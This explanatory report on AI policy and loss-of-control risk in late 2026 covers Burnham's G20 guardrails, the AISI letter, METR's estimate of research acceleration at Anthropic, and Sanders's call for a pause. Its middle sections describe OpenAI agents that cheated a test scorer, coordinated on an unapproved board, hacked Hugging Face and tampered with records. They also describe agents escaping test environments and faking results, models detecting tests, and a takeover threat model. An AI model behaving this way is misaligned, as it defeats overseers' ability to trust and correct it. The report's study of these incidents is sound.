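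Trump was due to host the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, in Miami in mid-December. His supporters had been claiming success at the G20 since the autumn. *President Trump Just Scored a Major AI Win at the G20* (Bolt, 2026), a partisan article from early September, credits the private sector, not regulators, with progress. Trump said nothing in Shenzhen to suggest that he would propose binding rules at the Miami meeting.

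### The two speeches and the five questions

| Question | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What harm? | Pandemics and biological weapons. He called AI potentially dangerous without naming a harm. | Unspecified "challenges" from AI. The harm he stressed was losing growth and the lead over China. |
| By what route? | Reckless laboratory research and weapons programmes, not AI. | He rejected the idea that AI would kill people or that robots would attack them. For companies that misbehave, he pointed to the Justice Department. |
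| How likely? | No figure. He treated a laboratory origin for covid-19 as a fact. | No figure. He dismissed the worst predictions altogether. |
| On whose evidence? | His own account of covid-19, which remains unproven. | Climate forecasts that he misdescribed, and America's lead in AI, which is real. |
| What action? | An end to biological weapons development, and an AI system to verify the convention. | No international control, no new regulation, a new name for AI, and reliance on existing law. |

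## Andy Burnham's warning of November 2026

Britain was due to take over the G20 presidency from the United States in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted the group to agree on international safeguards of the kind Trump had rejected. He explained why on 30 November 2026, at his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, where the MPs who chair specialist parliamentary committees question the prime minister. He said that AI might soon build its successors with little or no human involvement, and that humans had to keep control of it.

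Shortly before Burnham took office in July, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him. In September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked him in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute (AISI). Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also make people safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*.

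By November he was using the phrase "tipping point" in more than one sense. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that he told the committee AI had reached the point where it could become a technology that causes significant harm. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published the same day, places the tipping point in the future, when AI could improve itself without human direction, in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. Someone who heard both might think self-building AI had already arrived, but Burnham did not claim that.

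### The letter from the AI Security Institute

Most of Burnham's evidence came from AISI, which the government founded under Rishi Sunak to test frontier models. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to him on 29 November, and he asked the institute to publish the letter the next day. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) concludes that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. Burnham read this passage to the MPs, including the words about uncertainty.

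The Russian business site Inc. Russia gives a detailed account of the evidence, much of which came from the AI companies:

- In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of the company's research tasks. The figure in February was below 1%.
- The average OpenAI researcher was overseeing AI agents that each day did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work, compared with about half a day at the start of the year.
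- At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its researchers' use of agents in September cost about twice as much as their pay, leaving out shares.

These figures show that the companies are using far more AI in their research, but not how much faster the research is going. An agent can work for days and produce nothing that anyone keeps, and OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices. Anthropic had not recorded any case of AI developing a new model entirely by itself.

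De Zoete and Burnikell thought automated research might speed up progress substantially as early as 2027. They gave reasons why it might not, such as shortages of computing power and new training data. AI is also poor at interpreting ambiguous results, which is a large part of research. They said they did not know when any acceleration would come or how large it would be.

Their argument applies even if AI does not replace researchers completely. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand some of the checking to other AI systems. A mistake those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models.

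The directors were firmer about the state of safety research. They wrote that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence these techniques will be good enough for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes them as saying there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. This would be a problem even if AI never learned to build its successors, though the lack of evidence that safeguards will work does not show that they will fail.

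### Where Burnham went further, and where he stopped short

In the hearing, Burnham stayed close to the letter. His office's statement was less careful, because it left out the institute's "highly uncertain" and said that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. It also warned of AI development with "little or no human" involvement, but little and no involvement are very different situations. The company figures suggest that people are doing a shrinking share of the work. The institute was most cautious about whether AI could do the work entirely without them.

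Burnham could have said more about the institute's concern about secrecy. According to Inc. Russia, de Zoete and Burnikell warned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. Governments might therefore not learn what AI can do until companies have used it to build something better. A prime minister can act on secrecy more easily than on recursive self-improvement, for example by requiring companies to report which models they are using internally.

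### The four guardrails

Burnham asked other countries to agree on four guardrails. In plain terms, they are:

- **Control:** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- **Openness:** developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Outside checks:** independent experts can examine whether developers are managing the risks.
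- **Public benefit:** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, stays out of the hands of bad actors, and gives the public reason for confidence.

Nobody can yet fully verify that an AI model is under control. Testers can tempt a model to break its instructions, but a model that behaves well in a thousand tests may still misbehave in the next situation. OpenAI's agents hid their cheating before the Hugging Face break-in, so good behaviour under observation is weak evidence of control. A company's ability to intervene is easier to test. An inspector could order an unannounced drill and time how long the company takes to notice and stop a rogue agent.

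Openness requires a definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting it. Auditors could then compare a company's reports with its internal records. Without access to those records, outsiders would find out about a concealed incident only if a victim or an employee disclosed it. The government already has a model for the deadline in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

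Outside checks are the easiest of Burnham's guardrails to verify, because it is easy to tell whether experts have access to a model. Deciding how much access is enough is harder. Experts given a week with a finished model would learn little about how the company uses AI to develop the next one. They also need to be free to publish what they find.

Public benefit combines several aims and is too broad to check as a whole. A pollster can measure public confidence, but the public might be wrong about whether a system is safe. Inspectors could test whether a company checks its customers and refuses dangerous requests, but they could do little about a model that anyone can download and modify.

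### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wanted to turn the guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 leaders' summit in Manchester, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27 and 28 November 2027. If the institute is right that progress could speed up in 2027, leaders would sign the compact after it had begun to. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait for the summit and wanted work to start at once.

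AISI was due to publish technical details of proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December 2026, so that governments could discuss them there. De Zoete and Burnikell had told Burnham that they would soon present draft voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, managing their risks and being open about automated research. If a common standard specified which tests to run and what result should stop a release, governments could at least use it to compare companies, which currently set their own limits.

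The institute is well placed to write such standards. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other governments and the companies.

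Getting governments to adopt the standards will be harder. The G20 usually works by consensus, and its leaders' declarations are political promises, not treaties. In September the White House reportedly warned members to take a "hands off" approach to new global regulation (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain can lead through the G20 but needs the support of both the United States and China.

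A weak compact is probably achievable. Xi Jinping already talks about keeping AI under human control, and the accord Trump signed with American companies provides for outside auditors. Both men could endorse general language on control and auditing without changing their policies. An agreement that let foreign experts examine an American or Chinese laboratory would be much more useful, but neither government has shown any sign of accepting one.

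At home, Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It is meant to gain the benefits of AI while managing the dangers, so the same ministers will be responsible for promoting the industry and restraining it. That could help if it forces them to settle disagreements between departments, though they may well put the economy first when the danger is uncertain. Burnham told the MPs that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, and was now "extremely relieved" that he had.

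### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

In the week before the hearing, a cyberattack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits. Officials took some services offline as a precaution. Burnham told the committee that payments were continuing and that there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data.

He also said that the speed and nature of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. This was a preliminary judgment, and investigators had not yet identified the attackers or announced which tools were used. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause, a review of the lessons for other departments and a rapid check of cyber defences across government.

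The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would raise security standards for services such as health, energy and water, but the government had not yet decided whether the new rules should cover its own services. It promised only an amendment committing it to review the question, so the rules might not cover the department that came under attack.

Burnham added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but he gave no breakdown. Victims may have become more likely to suspect AI and report it after a year of publicity, so reports may have increased faster than attacks.

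AISI has stronger evidence that AI is getting better at hacking. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute first found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it was doubling in less than five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster.

None of this shows that AI is close to building its successors. If people used AI to attack the department, that was misuse, and a criminal can do a lot of damage with a model that has never improved itself. If investigators found that an AI agent had acted against its owner's wishes, that would be a loss of control, but not evidence of recursive self-improvement. The attack is a reason to improve defences, and it suggests why more capable models could be dangerous if misused.

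### "Incredibly worried"

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, went further than Burnham two days later. A Times Radio presenter asked whether he agreed with an AI expert who had said the possibility of human extinction kept her up at night. "I'm incredibly worried about it," he replied, as quoted in LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*. He did not say how extinction might happen or how likely it was.

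He also said that Britain had failed to build its own technology in the last wave and had ended up "beholden to companies elsewhere". The only way to reduce the risks of AI in the long term, he said, was to build it in Britain, "shaped by our values".

This is a reasonable case for a British AI industry but a poor answer to a question about extinction. If nobody knows how to make a very capable model follow its developers' intentions, a British developer will have the same problem as an American one. Building AI in Britain would give British regulators more power over the developer, which would help if they had rules to enforce, but it would also add a competitor to the race.

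Narayan had sounded more sceptical at the Labour Party's annual conference in September. Ahmed reported him saying that he was much more focused on present risks such as cyberattacks, and that the logical steps needed to make AI an existential question were "quite significant and severe". He was also concerned about biological and chemical risks, and about models going beyond their instructions. He may have changed his mind after reading AISI's letter, or he may simply have agreed with a leading question on the radio. On the day of the interview, he also suggested that people open a second bank account in case a cyberattack disrupted the first.

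### A country without a frontier AI law

Burnham was asking other countries to agree on rules for AI developers that Britain had not passed itself. Labour had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" in its 2024 manifesto. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the government had still not introduced a bill more than a year later. Burnham's announcements on 30 November did not include one either. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, had already urged him to keep the promise, arguing that the dangers, mostly hypothetical in 2024, had since become real.

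Parliamentarians had also been pressing the government. After the Hugging Face break-in, a letter in UK Parliament committee correspondence asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether ministers were considering legal requirements. In September, Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a new treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. Unlike a G20 compact, a treaty would legally bind the states that joined it.

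The lack of a law also weakens AISI, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider highly effective but still dependent on the companies' goodwill. The report that Anthropic had withheld a model suggests that this arrangement is fragile. The Cabinet Office responded that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Developers could still move elsewhere if Britain imposed strict rules, as Gill and Shepley noted. But Stuart Harvey, who heads a data company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. That would reach foreign companies that want British customers. Parliament could pass such a law, requiring openness and outside checks, without waiting for the G20, but it cannot solve the problem of control by passing a law.

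The AI companies offered some support for rules. Amodei had proposed principles for legislation in a November essay, including risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators. On the day of the hearing, he said Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to make the model safer. Burnham had spoken to him two days earlier, but nothing suggests the delay was a concession to Britain.

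Other critics accepted the warning but questioned Burnham's timing. Tom Ough wrote on the website UnHerd that taking so long reflected poorly on Burnham, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. Ough thought Britain could gain influence by building many more data centres and concentrating on models that anyone can download. Concentrating on such models would conflict with Burnham's wish to keep AI away from bad actors.

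No foreign government appears to have answered Burnham directly by early December. The Associated Press contrasted his position with Trump's, but the post it quoted was from September.

### Burnham's answers to the five questions

1. **Harm:** "significant harm", which he did not define. His only detailed example was cyberattacks. Narayan, not Burnham, said he was worried about extinction.
2. **Route:** mainly loss of control, if AI starts to build its successors faster than people can oversee them. He treated cyberattacks as misuse.
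3. **Likelihood:** no figure. He said that it "could" happen, and read out the institute's statement that it was highly uncertain.
4. **Evidence:** a published letter from the government's own experts, who relied heavily on figures from AI companies, and early findings about the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.
5. **Action:** a G20 agreement on four guardrails by November 2027, international standards drafted by AISI, and stronger cyber defences at home. He announced no law to regulate the developers of frontier AI.

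## What research shows about losing control of AI

Andy Burnham fears AI that builds its own successors, António Guterres fears "runaway" AI, and Xi Jinping wants AI to stay under human control. For these fears to end in disaster, roughly four things would have to happen:

1. AI systems act outside their instructions.
2. People fail to notice, or cannot stop them.
3. AI becomes more capable faster than people get better at overseeing it.
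4. The result is catastrophic.

The evidence gets weaker from the top of this list to the bottom. Researchers recorded many AI systems breaking their instructions in 2026, and in November they reported that AI was probably speeding up research at one leading company, but nobody has observed a catastrophe. People could also lose control gradually by handing decisions to AI, as British officials warned in 2023. This could happen even if every system followed its instructions.

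### Systems that act outside their instructions

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It intended each agent to work alone. Three researchers later spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents did. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on a message board nobody had approved. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. People had previously believed that only one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging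 Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Many of the agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they found a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the automated scorer into accepting it. The attack on Hugging Face was apparently part of their research into how the scorer worked. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. The difference matters for prevention because a company can lock away an answer key, but agents that want to understand a scorer may investigate any system that might hold information about it.

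The agents also organised themselves. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that one of them issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Another wrote "We should obey collective", hesitated, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own task, according to the investigators' report quoted in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

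OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for this test to measure the models' capabilities, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a model with its normal safeguards would do the same. The reduced safeguards help explain why the agents were willing to hack, but OpenAI had not asked them to cheat, work together or attack another company.

In May 2026, two months before the attack, METR published a report on 44 other incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents broke out of test environments, and others invented results or tried to cover their tracks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR access to their most capable internal models. The incidents were not confined to one company, but their frequency is unknown because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without incident.

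The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about one run in twelve. This rate depends on the models and tasks tested, so it would be a mistake to apply it to everyday use of AI.

The way developers train agents is a likely cause. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model many tasks, scores its attempts and strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. Nobody has established that this explains the July attack. The best way to find out would be for independent researchers to run the models involved and examine their training data, as METR wants them to do for serious incidents.

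### Noticing and stopping them

People stopped the attack, but only after more than one attempt. OpenAI later discovered that agents had been leaving notes for each other during training runs in May. In early July it took offline and rebuilt the system the agents were using, but by 8 July they had found another way to communicate.

The record was too long for the three investigators to read in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They did not catch it lying, but wrote that "we are not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". Greenblatt had no strong reason to think the model would sabotage the investigation, but he expects investigators to have more reason to worry about later models.

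Checking a small sample of the AI's work by hand can easily miss rare errors. If one in every hundred of its conclusions is false, a person who checks 30 at random has only about a 26% chance of finding a false one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 checks. Investigators can also check the work with a second model from a different developer, though both models might make the same mistake.

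AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Bengio and colleagues reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so developers could release a model without noticing a dangerous ability.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks the attack was a major warning and that there may not be another. She says in a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she is not speaking for METR or her fellow investigators. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that, compared with incidents six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

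That figure is an impression, since there is no scale for measuring progress towards a takeover. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers, which the company could switch off. To take over anything, they would have needed to keep running after OpenAI tried to stop them, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they could. Cotra's concern about the next incident is more persuasive. A more capable group of agents might hide its messages better, and the investigators already had trouble reading the ones they found.

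There is good evidence that people can be slow to notice AI agents misbehaving, but no evidence yet of a dangerous AI system that its developers could not shut down.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Burnham's advisers relied on Anthropic's figure that Claude led 26% of research tasks in August 2026. That figure does not measure the speed of progress, and Anthropic itself had found no sustained doubling in its pace.

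METR has since produced a more direct estimate. A small team spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The researchers used an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number, then compared how fast that number rose before and after October 2025. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they conclude that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers. Their results depend a good deal on the method:

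| Basis of the estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the tests | From 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 times |
| The researchers' overall judgment | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them |

The main estimate comes from long extracts that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the wider range and the lower figure of 1.4. METR's main interval runs from well below a doubling to well above it, so its estimate does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's own finding.

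The team is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, so if the pace has risen by 90%, AI would account for roughly 70 percentage points of that. The team thinks other causes were probably more important in late 2025.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for themselves. Those using its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The evidence comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had actually made them 19% slower.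 The tools have improved enormously since, but people may not have become better at estimating their effect.

Even if the employees are right, the company may not be moving 12 times as fast. Some parts of a project, such as waiting for a long experiment to finish, take as long as before. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the project would take about half as long, which is close to METR's result.

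#### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report and removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the researchers' conclusions but defended the cuts. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

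His second reason is a good one, since the concern is that AI may advance too fast. But it leaves the public relying on METR's word. METR has at least shown that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Among other things, it criticized the report's survey of staff as small and badly framed.

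METR agreed with more of Anthropic's next risk report, which came out in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Both can be true, because a warning threshold is useful only if a company reaches it before the danger becomes serious. Politicians who cite METR's finding of faster progress should also mention that it judged the risk from the July models to be low.

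#### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

AI can make research faster without setting off a process that keeps accelerating. Each improvement in AI speeds up work on the next one, but the next one is usually harder to find. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger.

Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster, but the next equally large improvement requires 30% more research. That improvement takes 1.3 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.08, times as long as the last, so progress slows even though AI is helping. If the new model instead makes research 40% faster, the next improvement takes 1.3 ÷ 1.4, or about 0.93, times as long. If that pattern continues, each improvement takes less time than the one before.

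Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself. METR's November findings weaken that conclusion but do not overturn it. METR saw no strong sign of diminishing returns and no major bottleneck that would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. However, it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information and is not confident in its current view. A company's pace could also double once and then stay at the new level.

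People still direct the research at Anthropic. METR heard that AI speeds up their work mostly by assisting them, though METR also saw signs that AI working independently would soon play a larger part. As McCandlish understood it, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. So Burnham was right to describe AI building its successors as something that might happen, since the evidence does not show that it already has.

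Some forecasters expect full recursive self-improvement soon. Mowshowitz writes that a "naive extrapolation" puts it less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. These forecasts assume that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as the first 26%. Companies usually automate the easiest work first, so the last tasks may take much longer. But cautious forecasts have recently been too low. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30% this year.

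Nobody has a comparable index for oversight, so the claim that AI is outpacing it rests on measurements of AI progress alone. To assess oversight, people rely on judgments such as the AISI directors' warning to Burnham about the limits of current safety techniques. Dario Amodei took a similar view in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying the recent speed of progress had convinced him that companies should slow down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". He knows more than most people about what his company can do, but his view is still a judgment, and METR's data on faster models cannot show how much safety research would be enough.

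### From lost control to catastrophe

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers set out the main argument in the journal *Science* in 2024. They noted that nobody knows how to give an AI system goals that reliably match what people want. A very capable system with the wrong goal could benefit from money, computing power and people's trust, which are useful for almost any goal. It would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not achieve its goal afterwards. It might therefore hide what it was doing and copy itself to computers its owners did not control. Once people could no longer correct it, it might harm them in pursuing its goal, and the researchers thought this harm could extend to human extinction.

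The July attack supports part of this argument. The agents had no reason to dislike Hugging Face, and they attacked it because doing so might help them achieve another goal. They also tried to tamper with records of their behaviour. But their goal was to pass a test, and they did not gain lasting control of anything. To cause a catastrophe, a system would need much greater abilities, access to something that could kill people, and enough time to act before anyone intervened.

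Early in 2026, before the summer's incidents, Bengio and colleagues thought that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for an irreversible loss of control, though these systems were getting better at working by themselves. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents could do more together than many people had expected, but OpenAI regained control, so the loss was not irreversible.

Experts can agree about all these incidents and still give very different estimates of the danger. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of serious disobedience at 90%, the chance that people then fail to stop it at 50%, and the chance that AI has by then outgrown their oversight at 50%. If one thinks 10% of such cases would be catastrophic, the overall risk is about 2%. If the other thinks half would be, it is about 11%. These numbers are invented, but the share of cases that would be catastrophic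 is the hardest to estimate because there are no cases to count. Surveys collect experts' judgments about it but cannot replace the missing evidence.

### The sceptics and their critics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think people will have many chances to catch a badly behaved system. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that before a business lets AI make important decisions, the AI must perform reliably in less important work. They say a system that took its instructions too literally, like the one in Bostrom's paper-clip story, would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They add that engineers already know how to limit what a machine can do by restricting its permissions, monitoring it and building in ways to shut it down.

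This is a strong objection to the paper-clip story, which requires people to give enormous power to a system they have barely tried. It applies less well to the July attack, which happened during a test, before anyone had given the agents a job. A system that conceals its misconduct might also pass the early trials. Even so, ordinary precautions would have helped. The UN's scientific panel blamed the incident partly on basic cybersecurity failures, which OpenAI could have fixed without solving any deep problem about AI's goals.

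Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He thinks humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals, and machines did not. He may well be right, but Hinton and Bengio's argument does not depend on AI wanting power for its own sake, because a system could seek power as a means to another goal. LeCun's point therefore applies less to agents that break into a company to find out how a test works.

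Another objection is that AI depends on people. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and staff, so a system that destroyed civilisation would soon stop running. This makes extinction less likely, at least until robots can do that work, but it does less to prevent smaller catastrophes. An agent that shut down a country's power grid while pursuing some minor goal could kill many people even if it had no plan for its own survival.

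Sceptics' argument that people have worried about losing control of AI for decades and it has never happened should not lower anyone's estimate of the risk much, because until recently no AI system could have attacked a company by itself. Those who are worried sometimes reply that if a loss of control is irreversible, the first case will come too late to learn from. This is a good reason to take precautions before there is proof, but it does not make a loss of control more likely.

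The sceptics therefore have the stronger argument about what anyone has demonstrated so far, but they have not shown that the danger is negligible. Their case is also harder to make now that AI agents have begun working together against their developers' wishes.

### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and said he wanted to slow it down. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Common Dreams wrongly reported that the company was "halting development of its most advanced AI models" for fear that humans could lose control of them.

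Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in the pretraining of Anthropic's next frontier model. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous quantity of text and other data. The company can still improve and use its existing models. Amodei wanted to hold the company "to a higher standard of safety" and said that no security incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

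He also described other measures:

- Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment, the work of making AI behave as people intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the models customers use now remain available.
- After finishing a new frontier model, the company will wait 14 days before using it to help build the next one.
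- Staff have found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems.

The last two come from UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), a Ukrainian report. It also says that Anthropic had recently suspended the public release of new frontier models. If so, that may explain some of the confusion, since a company can stop releasing models and still develop them. A release pause does little to limit recursive self-improvement, because the models that speed up a company's research are the ones it uses internally.

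The 14-day wait is aimed at that problem, but UNN reports that Amodei recommends a longer one, of 60 to 90 days. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, or about one a month. At that rate, a two-week wait would take up roughly half the time between models, while a 60-day wait would exceed the whole interval and force the company to change how it works. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait later.

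He called the six-week delay "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese developers is seldom more than six to twelve months. But investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed only 11 days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

His essay also proposes a law that would require more than Anthropic has done voluntarily. It would set "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. Researchers do not have an agreed way to measure whether safety has improved enough, which such a rule would need. Amodei said Anthropic would extend its own delay if it was not satisfied with its progress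 by January, so for now the company will make that judgment itself.

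## Bernie Sanders and the US Congress

On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. His proposals were much stricter than the speed limits for AI that Dario Amodei had proposed two days earlier. Sanders is an 85-year-old independent from Vermont who works with the Democrats and has twice run for president. He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had already drafted a bill containing both the pause and the ban.

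### The speech as an argument

Sanders's case has four steps:

1. The people who created AI say it may wipe out humanity.
2. Makers of other products have to meet safety rules.
3. Congress has set no such rules for AI.
4. Congress should therefore pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

For the second step he used everyday examples, which Common Dreams quotes. He said there would be an uproar if a toy injured children, and the health department would shut down a restaurant that made its customers sick. Casar had already called cutting-edge AI "less regulated than the average food truck" in a press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

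These comparisons support safety rules better than they support a ban. Inspectors close a restaurant that makes people ill without closing all the others. Medicines are a closer match for what Sanders wants, because a company must show regulators that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. That is a good argument for requiring developers to get approval for each advanced model. To justify a permanent ban on superintelligence, Sanders would also have to establish the much stronger claim that no evidence could ever make such a system acceptable.

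The third step is roughly true. Congress passed a law in 2025 against publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, but it has not required anyone to test frontier models for catastrophic risks. California has its own law on the oversight of AI companies.

Sanders conceded that his critics might be right and that AI might turn out well without safeguards from Congress, but he said, "I would rather be safe than sorry." A long pause could delay medical treatments, so whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how likely a disaster is.

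He also listed recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and said a classified communications system used by the National Security Agency had been down for days. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, he added that an OpenAI agent had hacked into Australia's healthcare system, which the Australian prime minister had disclosed in September. The Australian case bears directly on his argument, but the outages are relevant only if AI caused them, and Sanders gave no evidence of that in the passages newspapers quoted.

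The figures Sanders cites on public opinion are also weak evidence of concern about human extinction. He said that 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their communities, and that 46 of the 47 communities that voted on the matter chose to halt or limit them. But people can vote against a data centre because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills. He also said that 81% think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI. That figure is more relevant, though those people may want anything from privacy rules to a ban.

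### The experts he quoted

"I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts," Sanders said. This is a sensible way for a legislator to approach a technical subject, but the people he quoted were making different claims:

- Geoffrey Hinton thought it "conceivable" that humanity was a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence. He put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a few decades at 10 to 20%.
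- Yoshua Bengio said "we're playing with fire", because nobody knows how to make sure the machines won't turn against people.
- Amodei said AI systems were "unpredictable and difficult to control".
- Elon Musk thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control of AI in ten years.
- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* includes this quotation.

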